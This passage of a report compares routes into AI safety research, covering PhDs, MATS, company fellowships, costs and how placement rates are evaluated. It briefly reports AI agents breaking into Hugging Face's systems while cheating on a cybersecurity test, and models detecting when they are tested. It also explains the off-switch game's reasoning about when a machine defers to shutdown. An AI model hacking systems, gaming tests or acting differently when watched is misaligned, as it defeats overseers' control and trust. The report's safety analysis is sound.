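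A doctorate also gives people time for theory. Dylan Hadfield-Menell moved towards AI safety during his PhD at Berkeley. In 2017 he and his advisers described the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it should act. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the robot doesn't know. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and stops every harmful action, letting the person decide is worth

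E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than either alternative. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 6. If the robot were certain that U was 10, both would be worth 10, and it would gain nothing by leaving the person in charge of the switch. The advantage also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. The model gives researchers a precise reason to want AI systems to be uncertain about what people value, but it doesn't tell an engineer how to train a language model that way. A student can spend years on that gap.

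A failed project also takes up a smaller share of a PhD than of a short fellowship. Six months is a tenth of a five-year PhD, while five weeks is half of a ten-week fellowship. But the long deadline makes it easier to drift. MATS fellows have a research manager who can spot a stalled project, whereas a PhD student with a busy supervisor could spend a year on a poor question before anyone objects.

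Doctoral students at CHAI also get practice at supervising. Interns have worked with Shah on using the current state of the world to infer what people want, and with other doctoral students on reward learning and cooperation between AI systems. Fellows are usually supervised by others. Experience of supervising is valuable to the field because, as MATS found, some organisations are short of supervisors.

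Training in a research group can continue after the doctorate. CHAI's fellowship for people with PhDs lasts two years, renewable up to three. Applicants don't need previous work on controlling AI, and fellows may advise students and teach. CHAI also lists a research engineer, Ian Baker, who spent more than two decades building production software and wants to bring industry practices to academic alignment research. A student who works with someone like him can pick up some of the engineering that fellows often lack.

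### Places and funding

CHAI is small, with 20 PhD students listed. Three of them started in 2024 and one in 2025, and no more than five started in any year since 2019. The list is partly out of date, so some of the 20 may have left. CHAI gives start and end dates for 13 former PhD students, who spent four to seven years on their doctorates, with a median of five.

SAINTS aims to recruit about 12 students a year and 60 over five years, according to the University of York's *SAINTS CDT*. The PhD takes four years full-time, and taught courses and teamwork fill much of the first six months. Students come from law, philosophy and health sciences as well as computer science, and those who can't program attend a boot camp before they start. The first cohort began in September 2024, so its full-time students should finish around 2028.

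The centre focuses mainly on safety assurance, which means building an evidence-based case that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its suggested reading includes work on machine learning for treating sepsis. SAINTS is therefore more relevant than most safety programmes to hospitals and transport operators that buy AI systems. Students who want to study deception in frontier models may find a closer match at CHAI. A second British centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, is run by King's College London with Imperial College London. It concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and logic (*Training the next generation of experts*).

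The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* advertises a tax-free stipend for 2026–27 of £31,000 for students who qualify for home fees and £21,000 for everyone else. The extra £10,000 comes from *TechExpert*, a government scheme that will top up the stipends of 500 domestic doctoral students in technology subjects. Over four years at those rates, the difference is £40,000. York has few funded places for international students and doesn't accept people who want to keep a full-time job. It plans to open the competition for 2027–28 in November or December 2026.

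Philanthropic funders support students at many universities. The best-known safety fellowship is the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, run by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. The institute won't accept applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening. It lists 15 fellows: eight from the class of 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025.

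Unusually, Buterin fellows must also agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing the fellowship, even on a safety team. The institute believes that joining such a company does more harm than good. A fellow who took OpenAI's early-career job at $295,000 a year would have to give away $147,500, plus half of any bonus or shares. Someone who thinks the most useful safety jobs are inside those companies should probably look for other funding.

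The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems and people, is accepting applications for its *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* until 20 December 2026. It received 177 applications for its first cohort, according to *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. The 2026 fellows receive yearly budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing. Those who ranked in the top 1% of applicants can also get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Most fellows therefore need another source of income, usually a university stipend.

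Even a well-funded PhD student gives up a lot of money. An Anthropic fellow earns about $67,000 in four months, which is more than a Buterin fellow receives in a year and a half. A student who spends five years on the Buterin stipend instead of in the OpenAI job at $295,000 gives up about $1.3 million in pay before tax. Few applicants could get that job straight away, so most give up less. A student who would otherwise earn $100,000 a year gives up $300,000 over the same five years.

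### Where graduates go

Few doctoral programmes in AI safety publish a count of where their graduates work. ART-AI, a British doctoral centre for accountable, responsible and transparent AI, reports that its graduates have gone into industry and academia. By a rough count from its alumni list, five of CHAI's 15 former PhD students work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and another five at AI safety charities, including FAR.AI, METR and CAIS. Three are university professors, two work at other companies, and none works in government.

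The count is only a rough guide. It excludes Scott Emmons, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Russell supervised, because CHAI lists him as an affiliate rather than an alumnus. Including him would make it six of 16 at the large AI companies. At least one of the 15 left for a job before finishing the degree, and some don't work mainly on safety. CHAI was also an early and well-connected group, so its students may have had better prospects than most.

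The count understates the professors' effect, because they go on to train more students. Hadfield-Menell now teaches at MIT, where he advised Julian Yocum, who then started a PhD at CHAI in 2024. Zhijing Jin, a 2022 Buterin fellow, is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and runs her own lab. Fellowships can also produce future supervisors, but running a university lab almost always requires a doctorate.

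### What academics can't get access to

University researchers have less computing power than AI companies. If a high-end chip costs $2.50 an hour, the whole Buterin research fund would pay for eight chips for about three weeks. That is enough to fine-tune a small open model many times, but far too little to train a frontier model. Anthropic budgets six times as much for each fellow's computing. Many students can also use a university cluster or their supervisor's grants, so they aren't always limited to what the fund can buy.

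More money wouldn't give academics access to unreleased models, and without that access they can't help a company fix dangerous behaviour before release. If the company changes or withdraws a released model, other researchers may not be able to repeat experiments on it. Academics also rarely see deployment data, the record of what people ask a system to do and how it responds. Without it, a student has to guess how many harmless requests a filter would block in practice.

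An internship can solve these problems for a few months. In 2021, Erdem Biyik, then a doctoral student at Stanford, interned at Google, where he took his methods for teaching robots and adapted them to recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. Interns can use the company's code and data, but they usually have to leave both behind when they return to university. A student whose thesis depends on them may not be able to finish the analysis or publish it.

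Companies also give academics free credits for their public interfaces. Students can use these to run experiments on released models, but not to inspect the weights or see other people's requests. Governments fund shared computing centres where academics can apply for time, which helps with research on open models but doesn't give them access to a company's private models or data.

York's SAINTS programme has more than 30 partners, including companies, regulators and charities, which provide case studies and some real-world data. Students can spend part of the PhD working for one of them. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, a representative of NATS, which runs air traffic control, advises students to stay in regular touch with partners so that their research addresses real problems. The Lloyd's Register Foundation supports secondments to regulators and policy bodies.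 A secondment could teach a student more about how an organisation decides whether to trust an AI system than credits from an AI company would. But a project also depends on which data the partners can offer, so a student may have to fit her question to that data.

In an industry-sponsored doctorate, a company pays part of the cost and often helps to supervise. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, has put more than £40 million into two doctoral schemes, one of them for industrial doctorates. The schemes will fund over 320 students in three yearly intakes from 2026, at roughly £125,000 per student. The subjects include biotechnology and data science as well as AI, so only some of these students will work on AI, and fewer on safety.

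Those figures measure funding and can't show whether sponsorship produces better researchers. Companies can pick strong candidates and promising projects, so sponsored students might do better even if the sponsor taught them nothing. A fair test would compare sponsored students with unsponsored students who had similar records and topics. It would also need to measure more than publications, since a sponsor may want to keep a useful result private.

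### Is a PhD worth starting now?

Someone who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If AI systems can do most safety research by then, she may graduate with skills that few employers need. People who favour starting work now argue that the next few years matter most, and that a fellowship can get a capable person into research within months. They also point out that she can start a PhD later if progress is slow.

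The case for a doctorate depends partly on which skills AI systems replace last. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected AI to take over more of the routine experiments, whereas a PhD gives people years of practice at choosing good questions and spotting bad answers. The degree also keeps open careers that a fellowship may not, such as running a university lab. Students can contribute before they graduate, since they publish research throughout the degree.

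A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a person who takes a job now does a units of useful work a year. A PhD student does b units a year for d years, then c units a year afterwards. If people stop being useful in safety research T years from now, and T is longer than the PhD, the doctorate produces more in total when

bd + c(T − d) > aT.

If c is greater than a, this is the same as

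T > d(c − b) / (c − a).

Suppose an employee produces one unit of research a year, a student on a five-year PhD produces 0.6, and someone who has finished the PhD produces 1.5 (all invented figures). The PhD then leads to more research in total only if people remain useful for more than nine years from the start of the degree. If students are as productive as employees, the break-even point falls to five years. If students produce 0.6 but the degree raises later output only to 1.2, it rises to 15. Two people who agree on how long researchers will remain useful can therefore disagree about the PhD because they disagree about how much students achieve or how much the training improves them.

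The model probably overstates the case for a doctorate, because people in jobs also improve. It also assumes that automation makes human work useless on a single date. If AI systems instead make a person with good judgement far more productive, c could rise sharply just as the student graduates.

Nobody knows T, and averaging over its possible values can give a different answer from assuming just one. Suppose, with the first set of numbers, that people are equally likely to stay useful for 4 years or for 15. The job then produces 9.5 units on average and the PhD 10.2, because the long scenario leaves time to benefit from the training. But if each year's work counts double in the short scenario, when there is less time to solve the problem, the job moves slightly ahead, by 11.5 to 11.4. Differences this small shouldn't lead to a strong preference for either route.

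Students can change their plans during a PhD. Lawrence Chan was working at METR by January 2023 while still pursuing his PhD at Berkeley. A student who can take leave, do an internship or leave for a good job risks less than in the model, because they aren't committed to all five years. The risk is greater for a student whose visa or funding ties them to full-time study, or whose supervisor mainly needs help with routine experiments, because they would spend years practising the skills that AI systems seem likely to take over first.

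## How many researchers each route adds

Each route can train only as many people at once as its supervisors, mentors or company teams can look after. A route also adds fewer researchers to the field than it trains, because some trainees would have become safety researchers anyway and others take jobs that equally good people would have filled.

### Mentors limit the intake

When people learn through supervised projects,

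annual intake = mentors × trainees per mentor × cohorts per year.

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the largest cohort MATS had run, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS now plans three cohorts a year, which would train 360 people a year if each were as large as the summer one. This is an upper estimate because it treats the largest cohort as typical.

Mentors vary widely around the average. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows over the years, while several mentors in the Anthropic stream may share one project. MATS could grow by asking each mentor to take more fellows, but that would take time from the mentors' own research.

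Fellows who stay for the extension also need mentors' time. About three quarters of one recent cohort stayed. If 90 of 120 fellows stayed for a six-month extension, and a new cohort started every four months, there would be an average of 135 extension fellows at any one time. With the 120 in the main programme, 100 mentors would have 255 fellows. Extension fellows need less help, but three large cohorts a year would still require more mentors or more work from the existing ones.

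The other routes take fewer people. Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025, which works out at roughly 120 a year. OpenAI takes about 30 residents a year, and the SAINTS centre at York aims for 12 new PhD students. But a doctorate lasts about 20 times as long as a MATS fellowship, so it helps to compare training time as well as people:

| Programme | New trainees a year | Time each one spends | Training time from one year's intake |
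|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATS, main programme | up to 360 | 10 weeks | 69 years |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | about 120 | 4 months | 40 years |
| OpenAI Residency | about 30 | 6 months | 15 years |
| SAINTS PhD | about 12 | 4 years | 48 years |

SAINTS would train one person for every 30 at MATS, but provide 70% as much training time in total. The MATS row leaves out the extension, which would add about 135 years of training if three quarters of fellows stayed for six months. The OpenAI row covers AI research in general, not just safety.

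Adding up the rows would also overstate how much the field could grow, because the programmes share mentors. An Anthropic researcher who mentors a company fellow has less time to mentor a MATS fellow.

### More than 2,000 fellows a year

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (April 2026) draws on about three years of published material on hiring and training. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Kairos and Constellation, which run AI safety talent programmes, give the same range for about 20 research fellowships. The two estimates may have a common origin, since Żurek was a fellow on Constellation's Astra programme. Even with 360 fellows, MATS would account for only 14–18% of the total.

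The estimate counts places, and one person can fill several, so the number of new people is smaller. Kairos and Constellation describe a common path from BlueDot through ARENA and SPAR to MATS, and someone who follows it will finish several programmes before getting a first research job.

Places are still hard to get. According to Żurek, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship, puts the range for similar programmes at 1–5% and its own rate at around 3%. If the average were 3%, 2,000 to 2,500 places would mean 67,000 to 83,000 applications. The number of applicants would be much lower, because many people apply to more than one programme.

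Yet many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so the supply of mentors can't be the whole explanation. Żurek points out that reviewers who receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. So some fellowships are probably turning away people who would do well while leaving places empty. She suggests telling rejected applicants if they met the standard, and letting those who did go straight to the second round of a similar programme. This would cost very little and could fill some of the empty places.

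### The shortage of supervisors

Most fellows still need supervision when they start a job. In interviews in late 2025, hiring managers told MATS Research that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls. This is true even when the organisation has money for more salaries. For example, a charity with three senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors would be able to supervise only six properly, even if it got a grant for ten junior posts.

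Organisations respond by hiring people who need little supervision from the start. That makes sense for each organisation, but it means that few of them turn juniors into the supervisors that all of them need. Fellowships can't quickly make up for this. Suppose 360 people finish a fellowship in a year, and 5% of them are ready to supervise three years later. That gives 18 new supervisors, who could take on 36 juniors between them if each supervised two. By then, another three years' worth of fellows would be looking for work. (The 5% is invented.)

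Research managers could ease the shortage by taking over planning and progress checks. Żurek says they are particularly hard to find, although a good one doesn't need to be a great researcher. She thinks new training programmes would still be valuable if they attracted more senior people or filled gaps like the lack of research managers.

Kairos and Constellation think the field is getting smaller returns from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10%. They say a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a job in management, recruitment or operations may get hundreds of applications but five or fewer from people who meet the core requirements. They count about seven fellowships for such work, with around 300 fellows in 2026. Their evidence comes from their own hiring and from conversations with about 30 senior people. They were advertising the Generator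 Residency, a new programme for these roles, so they had a reason to stress the shortage of qualified applicants.

Some employers in the MATS Research interviews wanted four-week work trials, which they thought would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Shorter cohorts would raise the annual intake in the formula, but each candidate would finish less research and probably learn less. The trials would help employers choose among existing candidates more than they would train new ones.

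### AI agents and junior work

Demand for junior researchers may also fall as AI systems take over more of the work they usually start with. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. The organisations interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, later commented that AI companies still want people who can run experiments quickly, but admit that AI will largely replace those skills within a few years.

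This is evidence of what employers expect, and they could be wrong about the timing. Teichman suggested checking the predictions again after two years. But Google DeepMind's decision to allow coding agents in engineering interviews shows that hiring has already started to change.

Agents could make the shortage of mentors worse. Suppose a fellow spends 300 hours of a 400-hour project writing code and running experiments, and 100 hours deciding what to do and interpreting the results. If agents cut the coding and experiments to 100 hours, the fellow can finish two projects in the same time. But if each project still needs ten hours of a mentor's attention, the mentor has to find 20 hours instead of ten. A busy researcher might prefer to spend those hours on her own agents and take no fellow.

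The field could then produce more research while training fewer people. That would be fine for a few years, but juniors have traditionally developed judgement by running experiments and finding out why they failed. A programme that removes this work has to give them another way to learn to recognise when a result is wrong. For example, it could ask fellows to find a mistake hidden in an experiment that an agent has completed.

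Kairos and Constellation think that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work in the field. If so, the 2,000 or more people who finish research fellowships each year are training for some of the jobs more exposed to automation. Automation could also make experiments cheaper, leading organisations to run many more of them and need more people who can check the results. Nobody has published hiring figures that show which effect is larger.

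### What each place costs

For autumn 2026, MATS offers $13,000 a month in stipend and computing, or about $30,000 over ten weeks. For the longer winter 2027 programme, it lists totals of $19,200 for the stipend and $24,000 for computing. A fellow on a technical project who used the maximum computing budget would bring the total to about $67,000.

An Anthropic fellow costs about $127,000 over four months in stipend and computing. The stipend is the 2026 rate and may change for the next cohort. At the rates Exame reported, a place on OpenAI's Safety Fellowship costs about $150,000 over nearly five months.

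Lazarus put an OpenAI resident's salary at about $105,000 for six months in 2025. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025) raised it to $18,300 a month, or about $110,000 for the programme, plus equity and benefits.

| Programme | Length | Published cost per person | Cost per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | up to $67,000 | up to $5,600 |
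| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $127,000 | $7,300 |
| OpenAI Residency 2026 | 6 months | $110,000 | $4,200 |

The fellowship figures include computing, but the Residency figure covers only salary. Fellows may not spend their whole computing budget, and a resident who trains models on OpenAI's internal systems could easily use more computing than any fellow. The MATS figures leave out housing, meals and travel, which MATS pays for. None of the figures includes staff, offices, selection or mentors' time.

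Mentors' time may be the largest omission from the cost estimates. MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so their time doesn't appear in its budget, but mentoring fellows takes senior researchers away from other work. The value of what trainees produce should count in a programme's favour. An OpenAI resident works on a project the team wants done anyway, so part of the resident's salary pays for ordinary research.

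### What placement rates can prove

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited how 17 talent programmes, from AI Safety Camp to the Anthropic Fellows Program, measure their results. She used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the live page.

None of the 17 programmes had published data on a comparison group, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. When programmes discussed what would have happened without them, they relied on what participants said. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had announced, before a cohort began, how it would measure success.

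Her clearest example is BlueDot, which claims that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covers. If it covered only people who answered a survey, and a fifth of graduates answered, BlueDot would know of impactful roles for only 5% of all its graduates. The real share could be much higher, but readers can't tell.

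MATS published more than most programmes. In its 2024 alumni survey, 72 of roughly 157 alumni replied (46%), and 78% of those who replied, about 56 people, were working on AI alignment. The true share of alumni working in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were.

The true figure was probably well inside that range. People who had left the field may have been less likely to answer, which would put the figure below 78%, but some alumni with safety jobs were surely too busy to reply. MATS now reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. That figure covers more people, but the announcement doesn't give a response rate or a method.

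Even a perfect count would only show where alumni work. A placement adds a researcher to the field if it meets two conditions: the person would not have entered the field anyway, and the post would not have gone to someone equally good. If p is the share of placements that meet the first condition, and q is the share of those that also meet the second, then

researchers added = placements × p × q.

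Suppose 75 of 100 fellows get safety jobs. If 40% of them would not otherwise have entered the field, and 30% of the posts those people fill would not otherwise have gone to someone as good, the programme has added 75 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 9 researchers. At $30,000 a fellow, the direct cost is $40,000 per placement but about $333,000 per added researcher. All the shares are invented, but the last two clearly matter as much as the placement rate, and no programme has measured them well.

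In the 2024 survey, which asked about something close to the first condition, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining the two answers makes the result hard to use, since "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. People are also poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. Thomas-Walters was struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She thought people that motivated were the most likely to have entered safety research without MATS.

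Evidence on the second condition has to come from employers. The closest example she found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements of candidates the employer had not otherwise been considering. A hiring manager could say in a minute who the next-best candidate was and how much worse that person would have been. If Kairos and Constellation are right that research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, the difference will often be small.

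A programme is more likely to add researchers when a fellow founds an organisation, because the posts there may not have existed otherwise. It can also make research start sooner, which a placement rate doesn't measure. Jesse Hoogland estimated that the research agenda at Timaeus would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later.

### Comparing people who just missed a place

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out. Statisticians call the full version of this method a regression discontinuity design. People with almost the same application score should be similar in ability and motivation, so a jump in later outcomes at the cut-off is likely to come from the programme.

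Here is an invented example for a programme that accepts everyone who scores at least 70:

| Application score | Decision | In AI safety work 18 months later |
|---|---|---:|
| 60–64 | Rejected | 30% |
| 65–69 | Rejected | 34% |
| 70–74 | Accepted | 50% |
| 75–79 | Accepted | 54% |

At least half of the programme's fellows now work in safety, but some of them might have done so without it. The share working in safety rises by four percentage points from each score group to the next on either side of the cut-off. If that trend had continued without the programme, 38% of those who scored 70–74 would have been in safety work. The actual share is 50%, so the programme's estimated effect is 12 percentage points.

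The method works best if scores near the cut-off are partly a matter of luck. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first looked "somewhat above average" and "below average". Someone from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, replied that it accepts everyone who reaches a fixed standard, so its cut-off isn't arbitrary. They agreed, though, that the 15th and 16th candidates usually differ little.

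Small cohorts are a more serious problem. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between two neighbouring groups would be about 19 points, which is larger than the effect. A study would need roughly 260 people on each side to have a good chance of detecting a 12-point difference, and more to allow for the underlying trend. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, so programmes would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

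MATS would need a modified design, because its application score seems mainly to decide which applicants reach the mentors, who make the final choice. If 5% of the people just above the score cut-off got an offer, and the fellowship raised their chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, the average difference at the cut-off would be only one percentage point, too small to detect. MATS would do better to compare the last people mentors accepted with the next people on the mentors' lists.

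An applicant who narrowly misses a place at MATS may join Astra or LASR Labs a few months later. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants then measures how much better MATS is than the next programme, which helps a funder choose between them but gives little indication of what would happen if all the fellowships closed.

The study would be fairly cheap because programmes already hold the scores, and evaluators can often find out from public profiles whether someone works in safety. Evaluators would need consent or another legal basis for using the applications this way. Thomas-Walters also recommends publishing the plan before anyone looks at the data, so that a programme can't drop the study if the result is embarrassing.

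### Speed, outstanding fellows and screening

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, including people who might have entered the field eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months. If 100 people each start useful work six months earlier, the field gains 50 person-years of research, even if they would all have entered anyway. The gain is smaller if someone else would have filled their posts in the meantime. Thomas-Walters answered that a near-miss study could measure speed too, by comparing how long each group takes to get a first safety job.

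Another participant, drawing on global health research, proposed that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers, that the best of them want only the strongest fellows, and that good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. He also thought the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait if powerful AI may be only a few years away. These objections are reasonable, but a study of past applicants would avoid them because no mentor would have to take anyone they hadn't chosen.

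Kidd added that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, had made several detailed internal assessments of MATS and never published them. Thomas-Walters's audit therefore shows that the public evidence is weak, but funders may know more than is public. Outsiders can't check the unpublished assessments, and other programmes can't learn from them. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and ML4Good said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

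The respondent from ML4Good also argued that a study of people near the cut-off misses the fellows who matter most. In their rough experience, the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and they are rarely near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points can be true. A near-miss study can show whether a funder should pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist, because one founder who would otherwise have done something else could justify an entire cohort.

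Fellowships may help employers even when they add no researchers to the field. An organisation with two overworked senior researchers can't interview 300 people properly, but it can ask a mentor it trusts about five fellows. Thomas-Walters accepted this as a real benefit and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. The saving could be large where senior time is scarce, but it should be counted separately from the number of new researchers.

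### The same test for company programmes

A conversion rate has the same weakness as a placement rate. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows joined it full-time. That shows Anthropic liked their work, but not how many would have found safety jobs anyway or whom Anthropic would have hired instead. Anthropic's programme was one of the 17 in the audit, so it too lacked a published comparison group.

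Whether a company's fellowship adds safety researchers depends on how the company sets its headcount. If Anthropic has budgeted for 20 new safety researchers and would fill the posts either way, its fellowship can improve the choice of people but can't add any. If it hires everyone who is good enough, each strong fellow could add one. OpenAI says that residents' chances of a permanent job depend partly on business needs. Companies could make it clearer which case applies to them by publishing how long their safety posts stay open and how many applicants reach the final round.

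The OpenAI Residency may do better on the first condition. According to Lazarus, it looks for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience, and avoids machine learning PhD students and staff from other AI companies. Many residents might never have entered AI research otherwise. But most may not work on safety, so a resident who moves from physics to AI could add to the research that safety researchers are trying to keep up with.

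Internal transfers probably meet the first condition most often, because an engineer who moves from a product team to a safety team was previously doing other work. The company can check the second condition by considering whether the post she filled would otherwise have gone to an equally good outside applicant. If so, the transfer has not increased the number of safety researchers.

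## Who decides what trainees study and publish

Someone with a job in safety research may still be unable to work on what she thinks matters. She may choose her own question but lack access to the model she needs, or run the experiment but not be allowed to publish it. No training route does well on all four parts of independence: who chooses the question, who decides what to publish, which systems the researcher can use, and who pays her.

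### Choosing the question

An employee's research question has to be useful to her team. A resident joins a project the team already wants done, and a company fellow usually picks from projects the company's researchers propose. Neither is likely to spend months studying whether a method would still work on systems far more capable than today's, unless someone at the company already cares about that.

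Independent fellows and PhD students formally have more choice, but a fellow with ten weeks and no job lined up has good reason to choose a project that will impress employers. One MATS mentor wrote in an online discussion that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, the fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results. For a recent cohort, this mentor chose people who would be happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce anything. An applicant with no technical background replied that it had been very hard to find a mentor who offered that.

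A PhD student has years to recover from an unfashionable choice, provided her supervisor agrees to it and her grant allows it.

### Publishing the answer

Employees need their employer's permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic could be delayed by six months, and staff said it had become harder to publish work that made the company's Gemini model look bad next to its rivals. The company said it still published hundreds of papers a year. The report covered AI research in general, and safety papers may be easier to publish.

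A company that reviews papers before publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is correct. Suppose its researchers complete 20 sound studies of its safeguards, and ten find that the safeguards work. If the company publishes those ten and four of the others, 71% of the published studies will be favourable, compared with 50% of all the studies, and nobody could discover this by checking the 14 papers.

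Company fellows aim for a public paper, but they usually write it with company employees, who need permission to put their names on it. The same is true of a MATS fellow whose mentor works at an AI company. A PhD student with only academic co-authors can normally publish what she likes, although a sponsor that supplies data may ask to see the paper first.

Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it.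 OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

A few weeks later, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar people from criticising the companies over risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

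A California law that took effect in January 2026 meets some of these requests. It protects employees of frontier AI companies who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a grave danger to the authorities or to a manager. It also requires the largest companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it doesn't give employees a general right to warn the public, and it probably doesn't cover company fellows, because they aren't employees.

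Recent firings at OpenAI show that the limits on what staff can say are still contested. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the three handled. But a new employee who reads about the case could easily decide not to talk to evaluators at all.

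### Access and income

Employees have the best access to models, and company fellows have roughly the same access as outsiders. Researchers who use free credits can lose them. A PhD student who spends two years testing one company's models through its public interface may have to abandon the project if the company stops renewing her credits for any reason.

Employees depend on the company for their salary and often hold its shares. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November that Anthropic was about to go public, in what could be the largest share offering ever. A safety researcher there who reports a reason to delay a model may reduce her own wealth. Many people would report it anyway, but the company's rules on research can't remove this conflict of interest.

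A company fellow's stipend ends after a few months, and the company that pays it may be her most likely next employer. A MATS fellow's stipend comes from a charity but ends even sooner. PhD students earn much less than either, but their pay usually continues for several years, so they can publish an unpopular result and still pay the rent.

A trainee can be independent in some ways but not others. Suppose a MATS fellow finds that a company's monitoring system misses an obvious kind of attack. A charity pays her, and she chose the project. But her mentor works at the company, her experiments use its free credits, and she plans to apply for a job there. She may soften the abstract without anyone threatening her. An employee building the same monitor would have had less choice about what to study, but she could have found the fault earlier and might be able to fix it.

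### What outsiders and insiders can do

The best argument for training people outside the companies is that somebody must be able to publish findings the companies don't want to hear. A person whose career has never depended on an AI company can say that a company's safety test is meaningless or that the company should delay a model. She can also work on questions with no use in a product. The off-switch game, for instance, came out of a university group and helped clarify why a machine might let people turn it off.

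The best argument for training people inside is that much of the evidence is there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what outsiders miss if they test only a finished model shortly before release. A model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. The risk may depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model. The model may also detect that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo says tests of a final version couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

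Insiders can also change what the company releases. An outsider who finds a dangerous behaviour has to persuade the company to act, whereas an engineer on the right team can propose a fix herself. She still has to convince colleagues with other priorities, and if they refuse, she may not be able to tell anyone outside the company.

Where researchers should train depends on the job they want. Someone who wants to make a company's monitoring work should probably train inside the company, while someone who wants to judge whether its claims are true needs an income that doesn't depend on what they conclude. Both need to know how the systems work, so it would help if more of them spent time both inside and outside.

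### The dispute over sending fellows to AI companies

Outside programmes are less separate from the companies if most of their graduates want to work there. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* included a survey of which organisations fellows wanted to meet at a careers fair, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI came top. The result led to a long argument in the comments.

Akash, who works in AI policy, suspected that the companies' safety teams weren't the best places for most fellows. He would have preferred more of them to join METR or a government AI safety institute, or to start something new. He accepted that the companies' teams do useful work, but thought they could attract and pay technical people much more easily than governments could.

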